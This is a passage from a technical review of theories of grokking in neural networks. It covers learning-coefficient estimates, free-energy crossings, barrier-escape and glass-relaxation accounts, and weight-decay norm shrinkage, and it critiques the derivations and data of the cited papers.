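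In the formula, increasing the number of examples $n$ strengthens the evidence but leaves the same two solutions competing. But weights that have memorized 1,000 cells of an addition table get most other cells wrong, so a network that memorizes a larger training set needs different weights, probably with a higher coefficient. The coefficient of the generalizing solution can stay the same. As the training set grows, the memorizing solution's coefficient could therefore rise above the generalizing solution's and change which solution is preferred, much as the weight norms do in the argument of Varma and colleagues. For a fixed training set, $n$ only sets how strongly the loss counts, like the inverse of the noise variance in Langevin training.

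Cullen and colleagues also cite Watanabe's theorem that the average error of Bayesian predictions on new examples is about $\lambda/n$. The theorem applies to minima of the loss over all possible examples, but a memorizing solution minimizes only the training loss. A low $\lambda$ for the training loss therefore doesn't guarantee generalization.

If the generalizing solution has the lower free energy at every $n$, the long delay at the memorizing solution must come from training itself. Cullen and colleagues use the learning coefficient only to rank the solutions, and they attribute the timing of the transition to the optimizer.

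### Polygons in a model of superposition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests the crossover in a network small enough for exact calculations. The network compresses six features, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Storing more features than there are hidden dimensions is called superposition. Each feature has a two-dimensional weight vector, and at the most important solutions these vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon. The 5-gon represents five features and drops the sixth, while the 6-gon represents all six.

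The 5-gon has a loss of 0.0687 and a coefficient of 7, and the 6-gon has a loss of 0.0482 and a coefficient of 8.5. The coefficients differ by 1.5 because the 6-gon fixes three more numbers, the two coordinates of an arrow and a bias, and each adds one half to the coefficient. If we ignore the constant terms, the free energies cross at about 445 examples. The 6-gon also has larger weights, which the Gaussian prior makes less probable, and accounting for this moves the crossing to 601 examples.

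Chen and colleagues then drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets at each of several sizes. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples, as predicted. The switch is gradual because the coefficients are close. According to the formula, the 5-gon is ten times as probable as the 6-gon at about 470 examples and a tenth as probable at about 730.

A transition in the posterior need not occur in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples with stochastic gradient descent, an ordinary training method that follows the slope of the loss on small batches. At that training set size, the formula gives the 6-gon about 1,700 times the probability of the 5-gon. Runs that started near a 4-gon moved through a series of plateaus, each at the loss of a known solution. Some reached a 5-gon, but none went from there to the 6-gon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the regions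 around the 5-gon and 6-gon may be far apart or have a high barrier between them, or that the step is simply improbable.

They propose that the reverse connection does hold, so that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior. In their runs, each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated coefficient, the combination needed for a crossing as $n$ grows. Their calculations supported a counterpart for most of the observed transitions but were inconclusive for two that would occur at very small $n$.

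In grokking, by contrast, the coefficient falls while the training loss hardly changes, as Cullen and colleagues describe it. Chen and colleagues note that if the new solution has a lower loss, a lower coefficient and a lower constant, its free energy is always below that of the old one, so the two never cross. Grokking would then be a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' hypothesis, unless the constants reverse the order of the free energies.

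### How to estimate the coefficient

Exact coefficients are known for very few networks. Lau and colleagues estimate them by sampling weights near a solution with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}|w - w^*|^2\right)$$

and measuring how much the average loss of the samples exceeds the loss at $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\langle L(w)\rangle - L(w^*)\big).$$

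If the volume of near-optimal weights scales as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the average excess loss is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so the estimate equals $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues set $\beta = 1/\log n$. The $\gamma$ term keeps the samples close to $w^*$.

The estimates were accurate in tests on networks without nonlinear activations, with up to 100 million weights, where exact values are available. No exact value was available for an image classifier, so that analysis relied only on differences in the estimates between similar networks.

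The choice of $\gamma$ matters even at a true minimum. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, the exact contribution to $\lambda$ is one half, but the estimator gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}.$$

Cullen and colleagues used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 5$. With these settings, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 86% of its true value, while one with curvature 0.01 contributes only 6%. If most directions are that flat, the estimate mainly measures the total curvature of the loss and is inversely proportional to $\gamma$. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimates changed by orders of magnitude when they varied $\gamma$ and the sampler's step size on a single trained network, so they kept the settings fixed and compared only relative values.

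A polynomial fit shows the same weakness. Its exact coefficient is half the number of adjustable terms if there are enough data to determine them. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports lower estimates, especially for inputs restricted to a narrow interval. Polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so Lakkapragada's explanation that different polynomials can become identical there is wrong. The estimator more likely missed the high powers, which are almost zero for inputs well below 1 and so have very little curvature. For degrees of 500 and above, the 500 examples also couldn't determine all the terms.

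Away from a minimum, the estimate can even be negative. Where the loss has a slope $g$, the samples drift downhill, and in a direction without curvature this contributes

$$-\frac{(n\beta g)^2}{\gamma}.$$

With the settings of Cullen and colleagues, a slope of 0.1 contributes −1.8, enough to cancel more than three fully counted directions. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at high-loss polygons because the sampler moved to solutions with lower loss. For their more careful estimates, they reduced the step size and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. This approach works when the chain starts at a known solution, but a network in the middle of training often isn't at one.

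The size of the neighborhood also affects the exact coefficient. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the coefficients at the points inside it. If a neighborhood around a memorizing solution also contains an equally good but simpler solution, it therefore has the simpler solution's coefficient.

### Measurements on modular addition

In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated learning coefficients for one-layer networks trained on 80% of a table. For networks that had learned to add modulo a prime $p$, the estimate was close to $8p$, twice their theoretical value of $4p$ for the simplest such network. They suggest that the trained networks need at least two copies of the basic circuit, since every network had learned at least four. The exact number of circuits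 had little effect on the estimates. At $p = 53$, networks had between four and seven circuits, but their estimates stayed within about 10% of one another.

For comparison, they trained networks on random tables, which a network can only memorize. For tables of 5 to 25 numbers, the estimate followed $0.8p^2$, or about one for each training example, up to a constant offset. The fit was worse for larger tables, which they attribute to the networks being too small to memorize them well. At $p = 23$, the two trends give 184 for generalization and 423 for memorization, which supports the claim that the generalizing solution has the lower coefficient.

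Extrapolating the trends gives a rough data threshold. If the learning coefficient is one per training example for memorization and $8p$ for generalization, the two are equal at $8p$ examples, which is about 900 for $p = 113$. The transformers of Varma and colleagues kept much of their test accuracy with training sets down to about that size if they started from the generalizing solution. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the architectures differ and the memorization trend comes from much smaller tables.

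Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the coefficient during training. They sampled only in directions perpendicular to the gradient, to limit drift toward lower loss, and called this an "ad hoc" extension of the method. They report that the estimate closely followed the test loss even though they computed it from training data. A reader who commented on their post disputes this, arguing that the curve doesn't clearly show where generalization begins and that its steeper rise at that point could simply reflect the falling training loss.

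### Formulas for quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues derive coefficients for the kind of network Gromov used, in which $N$ hidden neurons square their input. They model memorization as lazy learning, with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. The coefficient is then half the number of independent ways that changing the output weights can alter the network's answers. For the generalizing solution, they let both layers vary. Each neuron has $2p$ input weights and $p$ output weights, but one combination has no effect, because larger input weights can compensate for smaller output weights. That leaves $3p - 1$ effective directions per neuron.

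Their main experiment has $p = 53$ and $N = 1{,}024$, for which the formulas give the following values:

| Quantity | Layers that vary | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing solution, lower bound | output | $p(2p-1)/2$ | 2,783 |
| Memorizing solution, upper bound | output | $pN/2$ | 27,136 |
| Generic late-stage solution | both | $N(3p-1)/2$ | 80,896 |
| Half of all weights | both | $3pN/2$ | 81,408 |

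The late-stage value is about three times the largest memorizing value, the reverse of the order Cullen and colleagues claim. The late-stage value is also within 1% of half the number of weights, so by the formula, the generalizing solution has almost no simplicity.

They call the late-stage formula a reference value and acknowledge that a trained network may have a lower coefficient. If the network effectively uses only $N_{\text{eff}}$ distinct neurons, $N_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $N$. The generalizing solution then has the lower coefficient only if $N_{\text{eff}}$ is below 344 when the memorizing solution's coefficient is at its upper bound, or 35 or less when it is at its lower bound.

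The upper bound is the right one here. On the cell $(x, y)$, a hidden neuron outputs $(w_x + v_y)^2$. Subtracting the output with the sign of $v$ flipped leaves $4w_xv_y$, and combinations of such products can produce any table. Random neurons are therefore as independent as their number allows, and the theorem Cullen and colleagues prove in an appendix gives exactly 27,136.

This still isn't a fair comparison, because the memorizing formula freezes a layer that the late-stage formula lets vary. The late-stage derivation depends only on $p$ and $N$ and doesn't require the answers to follow the addition rule, so a generic memorizing solution with both layers free would get the same value of 80,896. The frozen layer is also a poor model of memorization at this size, since 1,024 fixed neurons generally can't fit about 1,120 training examples exactly.

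The late-stage value is also too high for modular addition. At a smooth solution, the coefficient can't exceed half the number of outputs that enter the loss. The full table has $53^3 = 148{,}877$ outputs, which limits the coefficient to about 74,400, and the 40% used for training limits it to just under 30,000. The formula's value exceeds both limits because the formula assumes that every change in the network's quadratic function affects the loss. Changes to some terms don't, because those terms multiply two different choices for the first number, and no input contains both.

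On the training loss, freeing the first layer can only add directions, so the memorizing solution's coefficient would lie between about 27,100 and 30,000. A generalizing solution could have a much lower coefficient if its neurons share a few frequencies, as in the networks of Nanda and colleagues. Cullen and colleagues mention that such special relations between neurons may lower the coefficient, but they don't calculate it for the cosine solution.

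In their measurements, the estimated coefficient of the final network grew linearly with both $p$ and $N$, as the late-stage formula predicts. This doesn't settle the matter, because the upper bound for memorization, $pN/2$, is also proportional to both. The coefficient would also grow linearly with width if the network effectively used a constant fraction of its neurons. Panickssery and Vaintrob, however, found that the coefficient increased only weakly with network size. The two studies used different architectures and sampler settings, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

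### The coefficient during training

Cullen and colleagues tracked the estimated coefficient during training in networks with 100 random seeds, again with $p = 53$ and width 1,024. The networks grokked, and the estimate rose to a peak, then fell as validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out cells) increased sharply. The pattern was similar for other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

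The measured order therefore agrees with the claim even though the formulas don't. The fall is the best evidence that these networks move to a simpler solution, but it doesn't show a jump between two competing states. The published curve is an average over runs, so it would decline smoothly whether every run changed gradually or the runs jumped at different times.

A change in curvature could also explain part of the estimate's fall. The total curvature of the loss rose and fell together with the estimate until the end of the grokking phase, as expected if the sampler mostly detected curvature. Afterwards, the curvature rose while the estimate kept falling, so the estimate is not just a proxy for curvature.

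Cullen and colleagues also found that higher learning rates reduced both the peak of the estimate and the severity of grokking, which they measured as the average gap between training and validation accuracy. They interpret this as fast training favoring solutions with low coefficients. But a higher learning rate also speeds up training, which would shrink the gap even without such a bias. Higher learning rates also don't always favor the generalizing solution. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) trained networks with Adam on 20% of the addition table modulo 127. Learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to generalizing solutions, while 0.005 led to a memorizing one. In Tian's theory, both kinds of solution can exist for intermediate amounts of data.

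### Free-energy differences and waiting times

Lakkapragada tested whether free energies can predict the delay between memorization and generalization. Under the Arrhenius law in chemistry, the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on its activation energy. By analogy, Lakkapragada proposed that the delay depends exponentially on the free-energy difference between the memorizing and generalizing states.

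Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, 168 grokked. Plotting the logarithm of the delay against the free-energy difference gave a weak negative slope with large scatter. Lakkapragada considers this consistent with the hypothesis, but the formula as published predicts a positive slope if its effective inverse temperature is positive. In a second test, on 60 models of superposition, the slope was positive with one method of detecting transitions and negative with another, and Lakkapragada judges the result inconclusive.

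Neither test measured the height of the barrier, which appears in the Arrhenius law. As in the textbook first-order example, the wait depends on this height and not directly on the depth of the state on the other side. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barriers between regions of weight space to future work.

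## Barriers, noise and slow relaxation as causes of the delay

If the plateau before generalization is a wait in a metastable state, its length depends on the height of the barrier and the strength of the noise. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, report such waits in small networks that they deliberately trapped in a metastable state. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, searched for a barrier in a transformer that groks and found none. They compare the plateau to the slow relaxation of a glass.

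### Minibatch noise as a temperature

In Langevin training, the average time $\tau$ needed to leave a metastable state follows the Arrhenius law:

$$\ln\tau = \ln\tau_0 + \frac{\Delta E}{T}.$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the height of the barrier in the loss, $T$ is the temperature, which measures the strength of the noise, and $\tau_0$ hardly depends on $T$. The barrier causes a long delay only if $\Delta E$ is several times $T$.

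In ordinary training, noise comes from estimating the slope of the loss from a batch of $B$ examples, which gives random errors with a variance proportional to $1/B$. Each step multiplies the estimate by the learning rate $\eta$, so the random part of the step has a variance proportional to $\eta^2/B$. Moving a given distance down a fixed slope takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, so the total variance over that distance is proportional to $\eta/B$. Ersoy and Wiesner therefore take $T$ to be proportional to $\eta/B$. If a barrier makes the wait 150 times as long, doubling the batch size should square that factor, to 22,500.

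Minibatch noise differs from heat, however, because its size and direction depend on the weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that the exponential law assumes equally strong noise in all directions. For minibatch noise, the review cites a calculation in which the escape rate depends on the barrier in the logarithm of the loss and follows a power law in the learning rate. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) used the relation between fluctuations and friction that holds in thermal equilibrium to test whether any of six ordinary training settings acts as a temperature, and none passed. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) reports that, in a memory task for recurrent networks, the learning rate affects escape in two ways that nearly cancel. Only one of them involves the batch size, so the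 ratio $\eta/B$ alone doesn't determine the wait in that task.

### Linear networks trapped on purpose

Ersoy and Wiesner used three-layer networks without nonlinear activations, which simply multiply the input by three matrices. Their data contain two features, each a direction in the input that correlates with a direction in the output. The correlations, or strengths, are 0.9 and 0.8. Let $s$ be the strength of a feature in the data and $m$ the strength with which the network reproduces it. If the three layers contribute equally, each has a weight of $m^{1/3}$ for this feature, and with weight decay of strength $\gamma$ the loss is

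$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{2}(m-s)^2 + \frac{3\gamma}{2}m^{2/3}.$$

Ersoy and Wiesner print the loss without the factor 3, but their condition for a minimum includes it.

The unlearned state, $m = 0$, is a minimum for every positive $\gamma$, because the second term rises infinitely steeply from zero. Any other minimum has to satisfy

$$m - s + \gamma m^{-1/3} = 0.$$

When $\gamma$ is small, this equation has two solutions, the learned state and the top of the barrier. They merge at $m = s/4$, where the slope of the left-hand side also vanishes. The learned and unlearned states have equal loss when $\ell(m) = \ell(0)$, which together with the condition gives $m = s/2$. The corresponding strengths of weight decay are

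$$\gamma_{\text{equal}} = \left(\frac{s}{2}\right)^{4/3}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{max}} = 3\left(\frac{s}{4}\right)^{4/3}.$$

For the weaker feature, with $s = 0.8$, the two states are level at 0.295, and the learned state disappears at 0.351:

| Weight decay $\gamma$ | Barrier seen from the unlearned state | Loss of the learned state minus loss of the unlearned state | Lower state |
|---|---|---|---|
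| 0.0025 | 0.00000001 | −0.317 | learned |
| 0.20 | 0.006 | −0.087 | learned |
| 0.295 | 0.022 | 0 | level |
| 0.32 | 0.028 | +0.020 | unlearned |
| 0.351 | 0.040 | +0.040 | learned state disappears |

Ersoy and Wiesner measured sharp changes at 0.36 and 0.42, close to the values predicted for the two features, 0.351 and 0.411. Without the factor 3, the predictions would be three times as high.

They then trained networks with weight decay $\gamma = 0.32$ from three kinds of starting point. Networks that started with random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. To trap a network, they first trained it with weight decay just strong enough to remove the weaker feature, then reduced the decay to 0.32. These networks took about 5,500 epochs to learn the weaker feature. Networks that had lost both features took over 7,000 epochs to learn the first and over 10,000 to learn both. The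 outcome at a given time therefore depended on the network's history, as in hysteresis.

Ersoy and Wiesner describe the state with both features as the global minimum at a weight decay of 0.32, but this contradicts their condition, under which learning the weaker feature raises the loss by 0.020. The barrier in the opposite direction is only about 0.009 high, so thermal noise would remove the feature more often than add it. Using the measured value of 0.36 for the disappearance of the learned state doesn't change this, since the two states always have equal loss at 84% of that value, which would be 0.30 and still below 0.32. They also give a barrier of 0.003 at $m = 0.41$, while the condition gives 0.028 at $m = 0.093$. A figure caption in the paper gives the weight decay as 0.03 instead of 0.32. At 0.03, the learned state would have the lower loss, but the barrier would be only about 0.00002.

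It is also unclear how minibatch noise could move a network that has lost both features. The gradient of the error for each layer contains the product of the weights in the other two layers, so it is zero for every batch when all the weights are zero. Near that point, the noise shrinks with the square of the weights, whereas weight decay shrinks only in proportion to them, so weight decay is stronger than the noise. Ersoy and Wiesner cite a 2023 paper by Wang and Jacot on linear networks of this kind. Its title describes "one-way jumps from high to low rank", meaning that noise removes features but doesn't restore them.

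The best evidence for a barrier is how the delay depends on the learning rate. Ersoy and Wiesner measured the delay at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the delay was close to a straight line in $B/\eta$, the ratio of batch size to learning rate, with $R^2 = 0.991$. If the delay followed a power law in the learning rate, the same fit would give an $R^2$ of 0.91 whatever the exponent, so the measurements favor an exponential. But they kept the batch size at 64, so they didn't test whether the delay depends on batch size and learning rate only through their ratio.

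The slope of the line implies a barrier of about 0.15, or 50 times the printed value. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the network's many other directions in weight space. In their formula, however, this correction is proportional to $T$, so dividing it by $T$ gives a constant that shifts the line without changing its slope. With a barrier of 0.028, the discrepancy is only about fivefold, which an error in converting $\eta/B$ into a temperature could explain.

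A last experiment used only 25 training examples, with $\gamma = 0.0025$, and started from a network that had learned only the stronger feature. The training error leveled off below the test error. After about 1,500 epochs the network learned the weaker feature, and the test error fell sharply. The curve resembles grokking, although a linear network can't memorize such noisy data and this one never fitted its training examples perfectly.

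Noise probably didn't cause this delay. The batch size of 64 exceeds the number of examples, so unless some examples repeated within a batch, each batch contained the whole training set and there was no minibatch noise. The barrier is also negligible, as the first row of the table shows. A network with a weight of about 0.009 per layer would already be past it. At this run's learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent without noise would then take about 1,500 steps to learn the feature, because small weights grow slowly.

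### Counting the states of a transformer

A barrier can also exist where the loss is flat. If only a narrow passage connects two regions of weight space, a randomly moving network takes a long time to find it. This is an entropy barrier, since entropy is the logarithm of the volume of available weights. Kozyrev (2025), in *How to explain grokking*, models the plateau as a random walk among weights that fit the training set perfectly. The delay is then proportional to

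$$e^{S_0 - S_1},$$

where $S_0$ is the entropy of the region where the network memorizes and $S_1$ is the entropy of the passage out of it.

Kozyrev assumes that every additional training example removes the same share of the memorizing region and hardly affects the passage. The delay then falls exponentially with the amount of data, as Power and colleagues observed, but the rate doesn't match. In their experiments on permutations, one percentage point of the data was 144 examples and changed the delay by 40 to 50%, so each example would have to remove about 0.25% of the memorizing region. A network that has only memorized gets an unseen cell right about once in 120 tries, so a new example actually rules out more than 99% of such solutions.

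Zhang and colleagues measured entropy directly in a one-layer transformer trained on half of the addition table modulo 67. They divided the network's states into bins by training loss and test accuracy and estimated the volume of weights in each bin. Their method, Wang–Landau sampling, keeps a running estimate of each bin's entropy, raises it whenever the network visits that bin, and pushes the weights toward bins with lower estimates. Once the network visits all bins equally often, the estimates match the true entropies up to a constant. This took 60 million updates, or about 6,000 hours of GPU time.

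On the resulting map, ordinary training first reaches low training loss while test accuracy is still low, and then test accuracy rises while the loss stays low. An entropy barrier would appear as a dip in entropy along the second part of this path. Zhang and colleagues found no dip for $x + y$ or for the harder rule $x^2 + y$. For these rules, the states with the most volume at low training loss were those that generalize. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, which the transformer did not learn, the states with the most volume at low training loss did not generalize.

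Zhang and colleagues also found that the test accuracy of the most numerous states changes continuously with training loss. They conclude that grokking isn't a first-order transition, because the order parameter would have to jump. But training loss plays the role of energy in their analogy, and even a first-order transition can look continuous at fixed energy. For example, the share of boiling water that has turned to steam grows steadily as you add heat. A better test would weight every bin by $e^{-L/T}$, where $L$ is its training loss, and check whether two separate accuracies become equally probable at some temperature $T$. The sampled entropies are sufficient for this test.

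The missing dip is stronger evidence, but it doesn't rule out every barrier. Two sets of weights can have the same loss and accuracy and still lie far apart, so there could be a barrier in a direction the map doesn't show. The count also treats all weights within fixed bounds equally, while the training runs used weight decay, which would change the free energy.

The result also does not refute the theory of Rubin and colleagues, although Zhang and colleagues say it does. In that theory, the competing minima belong to single neurons, and the network's average output changes without a jump. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the different architecture and data may explain the disagreement. Their result does count against the simpler idea that a whole memorizing network sits in a metastable state, at least for this transformer.

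### Relaxation like that of a glass

A liquid that cools quickly can become a glass. Its molecules lose mobility before they can settle into a stable arrangement, and then rearrange very slowly. Zhang and colleagues propose that something similar happens to a network when the optimizer reduces the training loss very quickly. The network ends up in a rare memorizing state, where the gradients are too small to move it quickly toward the much more numerous generalizing states.

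Their experiments support this. When they kept the overall size of the weights fixed during training, the network stayed close to the most numerous states at each training loss, and the delay largely disappeared. They also built an optimizer, WanD, that adds noise and favors training losses it has visited less often. With WanD, the network generalized after about 2,000 steps, roughly as fast as with the standard optimizer AdamW, but with almost no gap between training and test accuracy. WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near generalization. To prevent this instability in further runs, they blended WanD with AdamW in proportions that depended on test accuracy, which an ordinary optimizer can't use.

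Most of the same researchers then looked for glassy behavior during training. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 20 transformers on $x^2 + y$ modulo 67. The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to 0.01 in the first 100 epochs, and to about 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. They also copied networks at different points in training and added slightly different noise to each copy. Copies made later stayed more alike, which the researchers compare to aging, the tendency of a glass to become more rigid over time.

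Both observations also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the weights move more and more slowly, so later copies have less opportunity to separate whether or not anything traps them. During the plateau, the weights followed an almost straight path. Trapped weights would move back and forth and end up close to where they started, so a straight path looks more like steady drift. The path became more winding only after the network had generalized.

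Chan and colleagues tried to shorten the plateau by disturbing the network. Whenever the path became nearly straight, they randomly swapped about 1% of the weights within each layer, rejecting swaps that raised the loss too much. Networks with these swaps generalized after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW. Adding large random noise to the weights had a similar effect. Strong disturbances can therefore shorten the delay, but they could do so either by pushing the network over a barrier or by speeding up a slow drift.

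A trained network may also be far from equilibrium after it has generalized. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared a network trained with AdamW to one found by entropy sampling. Both answered every test cell correctly and had the same weight norm. When both had to memorize 500 additional random examples, test accuracy on the original task fell to about 75% for the AdamW network and about 95% for the sampled one. This result undercuts the group's 2025 claim that a grokking network finally reaches equilibrium. But the comparison used only one starting network of each kind, and their training losses differed.

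### Grokking without minibatch noise

Grokking still occurs without minibatch noise, when the optimizer uses the whole training set at every step. Gromov observed it with full-batch gradient descent. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) attributes the delay in its own experiment to the order of the training data, but acknowledges that this explanation may not apply to Gromov's runs. Zhang and colleagues also used full batches for their AdamW runs, as did Chan and colleagues, who note that copies of a network stay identical unless they add noise. Thermal escape can't end the plateau in these runs. A large step could still move a network out of a narrow minimum, but the Arrhenius law doesn't describe that process.

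Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, measured how full-batch delays depend on weight decay, using a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97:

| Weight decay | Mean steps to generalize | Standard deviation | Power-law fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 23,618 | 151,987 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 27,091 | 65,006 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 4,250 | 39,554 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 6,064 | 21,152 |
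| 0.7 | 16,633 | 5,008 | 14,006 |
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 864 | 9,047 |

The delay is roughly proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23. Yang reports that this fit is within about 10% everywhere, but it is 26% too low at a weight decay of 0.2. The power law still fits much better than the exponential Yang tested, which assumes that the barrier falls linearly as weight decay increases. The barrier could still depend on weight decay in some other way. Yang calls the plateau metastable but describes it as a saddle point, which a network can leave without crossing a barrier. None of the three networks without weight decay generalized within 50,000 steps. This is weak evidence that they never would, since networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 also needed more than 50,000 steps.

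If noise has to carry a network over a single barrier, the network is equally likely to escape at any moment, and the waiting times have a standard deviation about equal to their mean. In Yang's runs, the standard deviation of the delays was only 10 to 31% of the mean. Yang trained just three networks at each setting, but random escapes would produce six spreads this small less than once in 100,000 tries. The small spread is expected, because full-batch training should give no such randomness. The same check on the 50 waiting times that Ersoy and Wiesner measured at each learning rate would show whether their networks escaped at random.

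Delays can also vary because networks start from different weights. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 30 networks learned relabeled versions of addition modulo 97. The training run's random seed accounted for about 93% of the variance in when they generalized. A seed can change the initial weights as well as the minibatches, so this result doesn't show whether the variation comes from chance escapes over a barrier. An experimenter could test this by copying one memorizing network many times and continuing to train each copy with different minibatches. The copies should generalize at widely scattered times if they have to escape over a barrier, and at nearly the same time if they are drifting steadily.

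## Slow shrinking of the weights under weight decay

In the most common continuous account of grokking, the network first fits its training examples with large weights. Many other settings of the weights fit the examples equally well. During the plateau, weight decay moves the network slowly and steadily through these settings toward smaller weights, until it reaches a solution that generalizes.

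### From Omnigrok to two theorems

In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark explained grokking mainly in terms of the weight norm. In their account, the training loss is low at every sufficiently large norm, but the test loss is low only in a range of moderate norms. A network that starts above this range fits its training examples quickly but generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk its weights into the range. The delay is proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of weight decay. They also produced grokking on ordinary data, such as images of handwritten digits, by enlarging the initial weights.

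Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved a version of this in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023). They assume that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, as in a ReLU network without constant terms. The network starts with weights $\alpha$ times their normal size and moves continuously down the slope of the loss, with weak weight decay. While the weights are so large, tiny relative changes are enough to fit the data, so the network learns lazily. Weight decay shrinks the norm as $e^{-\lambda t}$ and needs a time of about

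$$\frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}$$

to bring it down to normal size. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for very large $\alpha$, the network stays at the lazy solution until shortly before this time. Shortly afterwards it approaches a solution that meets the conditions for a minimum of the norm or, in classification, a maximum of the margin between right and wrong answers.

"Shortly" is relative to the whole wait. The norm always takes $1.4/\lambda$ to fall from twice a given value to half of it. For $\alpha = 1{,}000$, this is a fifth of the wait of $6.9/\lambda$, and for $\alpha = 1{,}000{,}000$ it is a tenth of the wait. A slow drift can therefore make the test error change arbitrarily sharply on a plot of the whole run, but only if the initial weights are enormous.

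Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, don't need large initial weights. They assume that training without weight decay would converge, along with some smoothness conditions, and let $\lambda$ go to zero. The network then first follows the path it would take without weight decay until it reaches the set of solutions that fit the data. After that, over times of order $1/\lambda$, it moves within this set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest:

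$$\frac{d\theta}{ds} = -P(\theta)\,\theta, \qquad s = \lambda t .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $P$ removes any motion that would leave the set.

The slow shrinking of the weights explains a delay, but not why the test error falls or why it falls suddenly. Both depend on which solutions the network passes through as its weights shrink. The shrinking can also end at a local minimum of the norm. If the network still memorizes there, it has to cross a barrier to generalize, so the continuous account needs a downhill path from the memorizing solution to the generalizing one.

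### How long the shrinking takes

Suppose the network fits its training examples so well that the slope of the loss is negligible. At learning rate $\eta$, weight decay then multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step. This multiplies the squared norm $V$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2 \approx 1 - 2\eta\lambda$. If $V$ starts at $V_{\text{mem}}$ when the network has fitted its examples, and the network generalizes when $V$ reaches $V_{\text{post}}$, the delay is

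$$T = \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}} .$$

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose this logarithmic law in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, but print it without the factor 2. They point out that a solution with exactly zero training loss can't be a resting point, because weight decay keeps shrinking the weights and the training loss has no gradient to oppose it. A memorizing state can still be metastable if its training loss is slightly above zero, because the gradient of the loss can then balance weight decay, as in the two-circuit model of Varma and colleagues.

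They tested the law on a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW on half of the addition table modulo 97, with $\eta = 0.001$ and ten random seeds for each weight decay strength $\lambda$. Multiplying the delay by $\lambda$ and dividing by the logarithm should give $1/(2\eta) = 500$.

| Weight decay | $V_{\text{mem}}$ | $V_{\text{post}}$ | Predicted delay | Measured delay | Rescaled delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
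| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 | 12,100 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,950 | 4,190 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 | 2,150 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,140 | 990 | 434 |

The predictions are within 25% of the measurements, even though they use no constants fitted to the delays. But the rescaled delay falls steadily as weight decay gets stronger instead of scattering around 500, so the law is incomplete. Weight decay alone can't shrink $V$ faster than the law assumes, so the values below 500 may mean that the networks generalized before $V$ had fallen to $V_{\text{post}}$.

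The missing factor of 2 also changes how to read the measured shrinkage. At a weight decay of 1, $V$ approached its final value at a rate of 0.0014 per step. Truong and colleagues compare this with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$ and conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinking by 41%. But the measured rate is 30% lower than the correct value of 0.002, as expected if the loss gradient slightly opposes the shrinking. Truong and colleagues also used the measured rate to forecast delays, which they overestimated by 34% on average. With a rate of 0.002, they would have slightly underestimated them.

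Grokking failed when weight decay was too weak or too strong. With a weight decay of 0.01 or less, no network generalized, which the paper attributes to the lack of a norm gap. But these runs lasted only 15,000 steps. If $V$ had to fall by about the same factor as in the other runs, the law predicts a delay of roughly 100,000 steps at 0.01, so the networks may have needed more time. At a weight decay of 2, only three of ten networks generalized, after about 44,000 steps on average, and at 5 none did. Such strong decay keeps the weights too small to reach a memorizing solution with a large norm. Ordinary gradient descent had this problem even at a weight decay of 1, where the weights shrank almost to zero before the network could fit its examples.

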